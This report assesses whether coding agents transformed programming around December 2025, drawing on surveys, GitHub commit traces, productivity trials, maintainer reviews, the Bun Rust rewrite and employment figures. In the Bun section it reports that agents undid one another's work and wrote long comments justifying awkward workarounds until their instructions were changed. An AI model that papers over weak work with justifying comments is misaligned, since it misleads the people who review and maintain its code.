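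The same Fortune headline says Karpathy "hasn't written a line of code in months", which omits his qualifiers "I don't think", "probably" and "basically".

Except for the wrong year, every change made the story more dramatic. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought Karpathy considered agents dependable and programmers obsolete. Booch's reply is a strong objection to that view but a much weaker one to Karpathy's post.

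### How far can he be trusted as a witness?

Karpathy is an expert on language models and an experienced programmer who had tried the agents on his own code before and after December, so he is well placed to judge whether an agent did what he asked. His experience is weaker evidence of how agents affect other people's work, because most of his projects were small, new and his own. He had no colleagues who had to understand the code and no customers who would complain about it. One commenter in bigwheels's thread was harsher about his admission that he was losing the ability to write code by hand, saying that he would never need a job again but his followers might.

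In February and March, Karpathy also had no employer whose agents he might want to praise. Kahn and Ma both described him as independent. He had ties to the industry as a founding member of OpenAI, but he had been just as independent in October, when he said that agents had not helped him.

That ended on 19 May 2026, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reported that he would work on pretraining, the huge first stage of training that gives Claude its core knowledge. He would also help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He called the next few years "especially formative" and said he would return to his work in education "in time". A commenter in Hacker News' *I’ve joined Anthropic* (2026) expected him to extend AutoResearch into something much larger, and quoted Anthropic's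 Nick Joseph on the plan for the new team.

The February post came 83 days before the announcement, the podcast 60 days before, and the Sequoia talk 29 days before. It is not publicly known when he and Anthropic began discussions. They may well have begun by the time of the Sequoia talk, so the talk deserves a little more suspicion than the post.

Karpathy's earlier statements do not read like advertising for Anthropic. In January he named Claude and Codex together. On the podcast, his example of a good agent user was Steinberger, who worked with Codex and whom OpenAI had hired the month before. Taking the job suggests that Karpathy meant what he said, because he gave up his independence to work on what he had claimed agents could do. But he could be sincere and wrong, so his sincerity does not show whether agents crossed a threshold in December.

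Karpathy told Guo in the March interview that people who work at AI labs face pressure over what they say. That warning applies to anything he has said since May, so his praise of Claude Fable 5 in June, three weeks into the job, counts for less than the same words would have in February. The pressure can also keep people quiet, so if he now complains less about Claude, that is weak evidence that Claude has fewer faults.

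## Did other programmers change how they work?

By the summer of 2026 most professional programmers were using coding agents, and most of the increase came after December 2025, but only a minority used them as extensively as Karpathy did. He told Sarah Guo that a random engineer's default workflow was "completely different as of December". If he was right, agent use should have risen sharply around that month, in ordinary firms as well as among enthusiasts. The word "default" also implies that more than half of engineers were doing most of their coding through an agent by the end of that winter.

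### The survey closest to December

JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells its own coding agents, surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026. It recruited most of them through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. Its report, *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), found that 90 percent regularly used some AI tool at work. But only 18 percent used Claude Code and 3 percent used Codex, the two agents Karpathy had named that month. Cursor was used by 18 percent and GitHub Copilot by 29 percent, but both products include autocomplete, so some of these people were not delegating work to an agent.

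JetBrains asked about Claude Code in several surveys, so the results show when people started using it. The September figure below is calculated from JetBrains' statement that use had grown 1.5 times by January.

| Period | Developers using Claude Code at work | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 to September 2025 | 3% to 12% | 2.3 points |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | 12% to 18% | 1.5 points |
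| January 2026 to May–July 2026 | 18% to 39% | 4.2 points |

The last figure comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which also reports that Codex rose from 3 to 16 percent over the same months. Growth was slowest in the period that includes December, out of the three. Some people convinced during the holidays may have had to wait for an employer to approve or pay for the tool.

These figures count users, not how much work each user delegates. Someone who was already using Claude Code in September could have started giving it ten times as much work in December without changing the table.

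### Using AI and delegating to an agent

Many surveys measure only the use of "AI tools", which would include pasting an error message into a chatbot once a week. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about such tools since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 percent of developers used them in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. But in 2025 only 31 percent used agents at work, even occasionally.

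In late April 2026 Stack Overflow repeated the question about agents in a smaller survey of 1,100 people. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the answers:

| Do you use AI agents at work? | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less | 8% | 9% |
| No, but I plan to | 17% | 4% |
| No, I use other AI tools | 37% | 16% |
| No, and I use no other AI tools | 14% | 21% |

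Daily use more than doubled in about a year, but 41 percent of respondents still did not use agents at all four months after Karpathy's turning point. The comparison is rough because the two groups of respondents probably differed in other ways too. The share of respondents avoiding AI altogether grew by half, which is hard to believe of programmers in general.

Programmers who did use agents mostly supervised them. About two thirds worked with a single agent, and 63 percent rarely or never let one run entirely on its own. Steinberger's practice of running many agents at once was unusual even among people who used them.

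JetBrains found much higher use than Stack Overflow did. In its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 68 percent used agents daily and 90 percent at least weekly. Growth between April and July may explain some of the gap. The mix of jobs among Stack Overflow's respondents explains little of it, since only 40 percent of its full-stack developers used agents daily. JetBrains adjusted its results to match the world's developer population, but it counted the use of agents "in one form or another", which is a broad definition. The share of developers using agents daily in mid-2026 was therefore probably between two fifths and two thirds.

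Stack Overflow's main survey of the year, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries but does not settle whether other programmers changed how they work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73 percent of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. That figure combines the two kinds of tool and leaves out people who use neither. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own site, and that the wording of the AI question changed in 2026. A small rise or fall since 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of a real change in use.

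### How much of the code agents write

JetBrains also asked the 15,000 developers it surveyed to estimate how much of "the code that you produced last month for work" came from agents, which is closer to Karpathy's claim. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports average estimates of about 47 percent written by agents without help, 38 percent by people with some AI assistance, and 27 percent by people with none. These add up to 112 percent because developers chose from ranges, such as 21 to 40 percent, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. If the figures are scaled to add up to 100 percent, the agents' share is about 42 percent.

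The average hides large differences. About 22 percent of developers had agents write more than 80 percent of their code, roughly the level Karpathy reported for himself in January. JetBrains sorted everyone into three groups by how they produced their code:

| Group | Share of developers | Code written entirely by agents | Code written entirely by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 6% |
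| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 75% |

In June 2026, three months after the podcast, slightly less than a third of engineers worked mainly through agents. A larger share switched between delegating to agents and typing code themselves. That is a real change from 2025, when most developers did not use agents at all, but it is less complete than the one Karpathy described.

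A survey of 7,258 web developers found a similar level by the spring. They said AI generated 56 percent of their code, up from about 28 percent in 2025, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026). That figure includes code from chatbots and autocomplete. The organisers warned, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that a survey about AI is more likely to attract developers who already use it.

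### What agents leave behind on GitHub

Public code on GitHub is a better source for the timing, because every commit has a date and many agents leave identifying marks. Claude Code, for example, adds a line to its commits that names Claude as a co-author. Agents also leave instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and some give their branches recognisable names. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that Copilot's agent and Devin open pull requests through their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them.

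Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 established projects for these traces. They checked about 400 flagged files, 400 flagged commits and 400 flagged pull requests, and concluded that at most 1 percent were clear false alarms. The same team's earlier paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), estimated that 15 to 19 percent of projects showed traces by mid-October 2025. By 21 February 2026, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent.

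Adoption grew fastest from mid-May 2025, slowed between September and December, and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. JetBrains' figures for Claude Code, which come from a completely different method, also show slower growth in the autumn. Robbes and colleagues link the new rise to the models released at the end of 2025. That supports Karpathy on the cause, but the effect on other programmers' habits came in January or later.

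Their measure cannot show how heavily a project uses agents, since a single commit is enough to count. Khosravani and Mockus measured agents' share of commits in a census of 180 million repositories, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). Excluding commits by ordinary bots, the share rose from 1.6 percent in December 2025 to 6.7 percent by March 2026. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) specifies that these figures cover only projects that had already adopted agents. The fourfold rise in about three months is the strongest evidence for a sudden change that winter. But in December, about 98 of every 100 commits had no agent's signature, even in these projects.

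The growth continued long after the winter. In *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the research firm Amplifying counted 7,700 public pull requests a week marked by Claude Code in September 2025, 18,800 in December and 514,000 in mid-August 2026. The number grew about 35 percent a month in the autumn and 50 percent a month afterwards. Some of this growth came from people switching products. Codex had been far ahead in September, with 82,000 pull requests a week, and the combined total for the two agents rose nearly eightfold by August, compared with 67-fold for Claude Code alone.

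Public commits credited to an AI tool also rose. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million of them in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier.

### What the traces miss

All these counts leave out a lot of agent work. Users can switch off Claude's signature, and it can disappear when a programmer merges several commits into one. Codex leaves no public mark when it runs on the developer's own computer. None of the counts cover private code, which is what most professional programmers write.

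*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 185,517 people with public commits signed by Claude over 13 months. If there were only 10 million professional developers in the world, the 18 percent in JetBrains' January survey would mean 1.8 million people using Claude Code at work, about ten times as many.

Signatures can also exaggerate a change. According to Amplifying, Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026 and was soon signing about a million a month. A count of signed commits from all agents would therefore jump that winter even if Cursor's users had not changed their habits. A signed commit may also contain code that a person wrote before asking the agent to save everything.

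New projects were much more likely to show traces of agents. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues estimated that 72 to 76 percent of projects started after August 2025 used agents, compared with 26 to 33 percent of older ones by early April. Commits attributed to humans added a median of 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, where the researchers think agents wrote many of them without signing.

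But those new projects are a poor sample of ordinary programming, and resemble Karpathy's side projects more than a bank's software. A project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within about seven months to qualify, which is much easier with an agent. Many of the projects were tools for AI agents, and one developer had started more of them than Microsoft had.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers a more ordinary group, 391 mostly small repositories in Java, a language common in business software. Agents helped with 16 percent of the pull requests. Few of those agent-assisted pull requests came before mid-2025, and 40 percent came in the last two months studied.

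### What companies said

Company statements are weaker evidence than surveys or commits, because each company decides what counts as AI-written code and whether to publish the number. Several of the companies also sell AI coding tools.

Guo's story about the whispering engineers and Boris Cherny's statement about his own coding show that people could work without typing code, but not how common this was. High percentages of AI-written code also don't show that the change happened in December, since Garry Tan was already reporting 95 percent for some start-ups in March 2025.

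In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Both can be true because an engineer can direct a change without typing any code, for example by explaining a bug, rejecting the first fix and accepting the second. Judged by who writes the code, Google's engineers had changed how they worked about as much as Karpathy claimed, but they were still involved in all but about one in eight changes.

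In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues found that large organisations varied widely in how many of their public projects contained agent instruction or configuration files: 26 percent for Microsoft, 10 percent for Google, 4 percent for Kubernetes and 2 percent for HashiCorp. The average for all projects was 12 percent. Google's low figure suggests that a company's public code may reveal little about what its engineers do internally.

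### From 20 to 60 percent

*An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post from early 2026 on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, describes a more typical experience than Karpathy's. It estimates that agents had helped with 20 percent of the coding effort in August 2025 and about 60 percent by the time of writing. The estimate is rough, and the author thought a more skilled user might have reached higher figures. Karpathy was also talking about code that agents wrote, which is a stricter standard than "helped with."

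The author noticed two big improvements in the agents, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January. This account also supports Karpathy's date, but not the idea that agents went from failing to working all at once.

The remaining 40 percent was partly a choice. The author was writing research software in which the code itself was the result, so it was impossible to specify everything in advance. The author also wanted the code to stay readable for people. Typing a few lines was a way of having ideas, like scribbling on the back of an envelope, and the author said, "I don't think I'll ever stop writing code". Running several agents at once was tiring because each needed serious thought. Better models might reduce some of these obstacles, but they would not remove the author's wish to think by writing code.

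### Who changed, and who did not

Programmers who could choose their own tools and had little old code to protect changed first. Ronacher changed half a year before Karpathy, and many individuals starting new projects followed that winter. Experience seems to have helped more than youth. In JetBrains' summer survey, about a quarter of senior developers had agents write over 80 percent of their code. The share was smaller among juniors, who more often wrote code themselves with AI assistance.

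Most of the others followed between January and the summer of 2026, and they usually mixed agents with older habits. Even among heavy users of Claude Code and Codex, only about half were in JetBrains' group of agentic coders. Programmers also adopted agents for some tasks long before other tasks. In Stack Overflow's main survey, 67 percent of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

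Adoption was slower in ordinary industries but still substantial. In April, 55 percent of Stack Overflow's respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 36 percent in healthcare, 35 percent in government, 31 percent in banking and 17 percent in energy. The survey had only 1,100 respondents in total, so the figures for single industries are imprecise. They still suggest that many programmers in healthcare and government, whose work Karpathy could not see from San Francisco, used agents daily, though most did not.

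About 23 percent of professional developers still wrote most of their code by hand in the summer of 2026. Programmers who mainly used C and C++, languages common in operating systems and devices, wrote an average of 38 percent of their code without any AI. About 16 percent of developers in Europe and the UK left more than 80 percent of their code to agents, half the share who did so in China, Japan and South Korea.

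## Did agents make software development faster, and was the software good?

Coding agents probably helped programmers finish more work in 2026, but by much less than programmers believed. Studies inside two companies estimated that AI tools increased the number of finished changes by roughly 25% to 40%, while technical workers in a survey that spring typically said they worked three times as fast with AI. There is less evidence on quality, and it is more mixed. The most impressive result came from a rewrite of an existing program, a kind of job that suits agents unusually well.

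### Feeling faster and being faster

Karpathy estimated that his camera dashboard would have taken him a weekend without an agent. He may well be right, but he did not also build it without one to check. Programmers rarely do, so when they say that an agent saved them time, they are usually comparing how long a task took with their own estimate of how long it would have taken without the agent.

In the first half of 2025, METR tested such impressions with 16 programmers, who completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. The programmers first described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then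 determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they thought it had saved them 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and a programmer who thought AI had saved 20 percent would estimate that the same task takes 89 minutes without it.

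The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how much AI would help. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a time saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

In screen recordings, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why the work felt faster even though it was slower.

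The trial is now out of date because it used models released well before the winter of 2025. Becker and colleagues also warned that small new projects might see large speedups, and most of Karpathy's side projects were small and new. But the gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and what the trial measured is still a good reason to discount anyone's estimate of their own speed, including Karpathy's.

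### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results moved in the agents' favour:

| Trial | Programmers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
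| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR also has limited trust in the newer estimates because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

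Trial results can understate most of the benefit of agents if programmers leave out the few tasks that agents speed up most. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without an agent, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with an agent. The agent cuts the total by 47 percent, from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

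The same thing happened to some extent in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had not submitted important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. They also left out large new projects, which were harder to describe as neat tasks. The 19 percent slowdown may therefore also be too pessimistic, at least for these programmers' work as a whole.

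METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long one task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

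The refusals show that programmers valued agents, but not necessarily that the agents saved them time. Many participants in the first trial also kept using Cursor after AI had slowed them down.

### Faster at what?

Someone can work much faster without producing much more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their speed and the value of their work between February and April 2026. The median answers were 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the value question.

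METR illustrates the difference with a dashboard. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive page for some data in an hour instead of a week. The speedup is real, but without AI the researcher would never have spent a week on the page, because it wasn't worth that much time. Karpathy's camera page may be a similar case. Epoch AI likewise says that estimates of how long an engineer would have needed to produce an agent's output by hand are an upper limit on the time saved, because people without AI "would build less, or build differently".

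METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the gap in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had public work that it could inspect, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Lines, commits and releases

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by counting what programmers produce, but some counts rise even when nobody gets more done. Lines of code are the least reliable count. In the 2025 trial, programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, yet took longer to finish. By this measure, an agent that writes 1,000 lines where 100 would do, as in Karpathy's January complaint, looks ten times as productive as one that writes 100.

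Commit counts are not a much better measure, because a programmer may save a day's work in one commit while an agent may save the same work in ten. Pull requests are closer to finished work, but a programmer can split one large request into several small ones.

In *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), Demirer and colleagues compared several of these measures for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimated that the move to autonomous agents had raised the number of commits by 180 percent in total, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and the number of releases (versions made available to users) by 30 percent. That works out to more than twice as many commits per release as before. Some of those releases may be bigger or better, but much of the extra activity evidently didn't lead to more releases.

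*The Customer Is the Builder* describes what appears to be the same research, which found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

### Two companies in early 2026

The best-known early figure is GitHub's report that programmers with Copilot finished 55 percent faster in a test where 95 people built a simple web server. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that a later experiment in three organisations found roughly half that gain. Neither study tested agents like those of 2026.

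In early January 2026, Microsoft's engineers began to make wider use of two coding agents that run in a terminal window, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, though some had had Claude Code since late 2025. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who were using either tool in the week of 5 January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools. Their statistical model used data from the previous 461 days to relate the adopters' output to that of engineers who never used the tools, then predicted the adopters' output up to 29 April from the other engineers' output over the same period.

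The adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. As a check, the researchers also ran the model as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, when nothing had changed, and found a difference of about −1 percent, close to the expected zero. The gain was still present in March and April, so novelty alone doesn't explain it.

This is the best evidence that the agents of that winter increased output at a large, ordinary employer. The 24 percent excludes the effect of earlier AI tools, because Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors for years. But the engineers chose whether to adopt agents, and one who started a busy new project in January might have tried an agent because of the project and merged more code even without the agent's help.

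All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose this affiliation, which matters most for their comparison of Copilot CLI with Claude Code. Engineers merged 25 percent more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11 percent more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The difference could partly reflect who used each tool and for what.

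*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.31 times their earlier level at a company that ordered its engineers to double their output. When the researchers compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and removed changes that affected everybody in the same month, the figure was between 1.27 and 1.41. This estimate may be too low, because the method also removes any gain from a better model that reached the whole company at once. The raw figure may be too high, because engineers who have to double their pull requests have a reason to make them smaller.

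As output grew, the company's spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, even without counting its Cursor subscriptions or the engineers' time.

### Nineteen days without the strongest model

If better models help programmers finish more work, programmers should finish less when they lose the best model. A US export control directive cut off all access to that model, Claude Fable 5, for 19 days in June 2026.

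*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test made from real software problems. The study compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

The ban made almost no difference. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests that programmers merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The former Fable users did not slow down either, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the ban and 5.2 after it ended. Hua also found that programmers who upgraded to newer Claude models during 2026 merged 2.4 percent more pull requests per week than those who did not, but this difference could easily be chance.

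The merge rate had little room to rise, because programmers who later upgraded were already merging 94.5 percent of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmer who wrote the change had merged 95 percent, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these projects therefore mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied with the change. The number of merges per week had no upper limit, but it did not clearly rise.

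Hua suspects that programmers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. That fits the idea of a threshold. Once an agent can fix the online shop's page count, the programmer gains from a stronger agent only by attempting harder jobs. The upgrades all took place after January 2026, so the study doesn't test whether the models of late 2025 got more done than those of the summer.

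### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The people in charge of a project may not want a change even if it passes every test. For example, an agent could fix the shop's page count by writing a new rounding function, although the project already has one. The customer would see all the products, but somebody would have to maintain two functions that do the same job.

METR (2026) measured how often this kind of problem matters. Four maintainers from three well-known projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models, along with changes by people that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 percent of the changes by people, so METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure. A model with 34 percent of its changes approved would score 50 percent.

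By that standard, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The models got only one attempt, whereas a person would normally revise a change after criticism. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before the winter releases. It improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality. Later models probably do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the benchmark scores that companies advertise.

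Microsoft's .NET team reviewed agents' work more strictly. It maintains what Microsoft calls one of the most scrutinised open-source codebases in the world, and began using Copilot's cloud agent on it in May 2025. Ten months later, Microsoft reported that the agent had opened 878 pull requests and that the team had merged 535 of them, or 61 percent. That is far below the 94.5 percent among programmers who mostly approved their own work, though some of the unmerged pull requests may have been experiments or still under discussion rather than bad.

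Researchers have less evidence about what happens after code is merged. Hua found no change in the share of pull requests that failed automatic checks when programmers upgraded their model. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that a survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI use in 2025 to faster but less stable delivery. The survey was observational, so AI may not have caused the instability. Neither Hua nor Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted security holes or duplicated code, which can go unnoticed in merged code for months.

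Some errors take an expert to find. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist who supervised an agent and noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although it had passed the numerical tests. A reviewer who knew programming but not physics would probably have approved it.

Luu, who favours testing over human review, thinks quality depends on what the tests force agents to preserve. Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade" in a project that takes in hundreds of agent-written changes a day. If no test measures how quickly the shop's pages load, for example, they will probably get slower, because nothing stops a change from adding a few milliseconds.

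### The work that isn't writing code

Even a perfect coding agent would leave most of the work in a typical project still to be done. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of software development. The rest includes finding out what people want, designing the program, and reviewing, testing and releasing it.

If writing code takes a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its former time. As in the earlier example of an engineer's week, making 30 percent of the work ten times faster leaves 73 percent of the original time. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, 70 percent would remain.

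Suppose the shop's wish lists take a team 100 hours. The saving shrinks if the agent's code is harder to review, and grows if agents help with other work too:

| | Writing | Review | Everything else | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Writing is ten times faster | 3 | 20 | 50 | 73 |
| Review also takes twice as long | 3 | 40 | 50 | 93 |
| Agents instead halve review and everything else | 3 | 10 | 25 | 38 |

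A team that needs 73 hours instead of 100 can finish 37 percent more projects in the same time. That is within the range of gains at the two companies, though the match may be a coincidence. Still, the arithmetic shows that a programmer who reports writing code ten times faster and a manager who sees an improvement of about a third can both be right.

Agents can save a person's attention without delivering a feature any sooner. A senior engineer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding task often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, plus several more to report errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. At 12 minutes each, 15 rounds would take three hours, perhaps longer than the engineer would have needed alone. But the engineer spent the waiting time in meetings or reviewing other people's work.

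### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Writing code is a much larger share of the work when the program already exists. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. It had memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. The language Rust rejects many such errors before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the whole program into Rust in May 2026, taking 11 days from the first step to the merge.

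Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He also used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. He is not a neutral source, but his account is far more detailed than most others of its kind.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and had it write up the results as a guide. He then tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

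When Sumner extended this to all 1,448 files, the agents began undoing each other's work within two minutes. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the project. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they finished the translation in about two days, then spent around 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compilation errors.

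The next step was to run Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version the same way they had tested the Zig one. In the first full runs, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports, and he says that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

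When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. For example, when they were writing long comments to excuse awkward workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

### Why a rewrite suits agents

Developers start a new feature unsure of what people want, but in a rewrite they can settle nearly every such question by checking the old program. An agent that doesn't know what should happen when a file is empty can read the old code, and the tests will usually catch a wrong guess. The job also divides into hundreds of files that agents can translate at the same time. Most of the work is writing and fixing code, so doing that faster speeds up nearly the whole job.

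Sumner thinks rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. The agents' work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $55,000 per engineer-year, not counting his own time. But he says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. Three engineer-years is therefore an upper limit on what the agents saved, for the reason Epoch AI gives.

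The new version was better in ways users could measure. In one test that ran the same job 2,000 times, the old Bun used 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one used 0.6. After Claude Code switched to the new version in June, it started 10 percent faster on Linux.

The tests did not catch every fault. By July, Sumner knew of 19 that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the program did a necessary step inside an "assert", a statement that checks an assumption. Zig runs that step in every version of the program, but the Rust statement that the agents used is left out of the version that users get, so the program worked correctly for developers but skipped the step for users.

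The 11 days also cover only the work up to the merge. Bun's team then ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up random tests that run around the clock. The first official release in Rust was still only a preview when Sumner published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge.

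## What happened to programming jobs and to learning the trade?

US software employment held up fairly well through late 2026, but beginners found it much harder to get a first job. Most of that decline in beginners' prospects came before December 2025, so the agents Karpathy described can explain only part of it. In March 2026 he was "cautiously optimistic" about programmers' jobs.

### Cheaper software and more of it

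On No Priors, Sarah Guo said that demand for engineers was still rising. Karpathy answered that software had been scarce because it was too expensive, so people would want much more of it once it became cheap. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Karpathy's example was the cash machine. It made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, although people had feared the machine would replace them.

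By June Karpathy noticed the effect in himself. "The Jevon's paradox kicks in", he wrote in a comment on Claude Fable 5 that Willison (2026) reproduced, and he suggested making a project's test suite ten times larger or building an experiment tracker for that project alone. But demand for software isn't the same as demand for programmers, because when Karpathy wants another dashboard, he asks Claude instead of hiring someone to build it.

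Karpathy also thought that experts would gain the most, as he had said in February when he rejected the word "prompters". He called the long term uncertain and a matter for economists. He was gloomier about AI researchers, who he thought were "automating themselves away". According to the Versolexis transcript, he used to tell colleagues at OpenAI that if they succeeded, they would all be out of a job.

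### How much more software would people have to want?

The number of programmers depends on how many projects customers order and how much labour each one takes. If agents halve the labour per project, customers have to order more than twice as many projects before employment grows. The table starts with 100 programmers:

| Labour per project, compared with before | Jobs if demand stays the same | Jobs if demand grows by half | Jobs if demand doubles | Growth in demand that keeps 100 jobs |
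|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73 | 110 | 146 | 37% |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 40 | 400% |

The first row shows the team from the previous section that needed 73 hours for a project instead of 100. With savings of that size, a modest rise in demand keeps everyone employed. If agents take over four fifths of the work, customers have to order five times as much for the same result.

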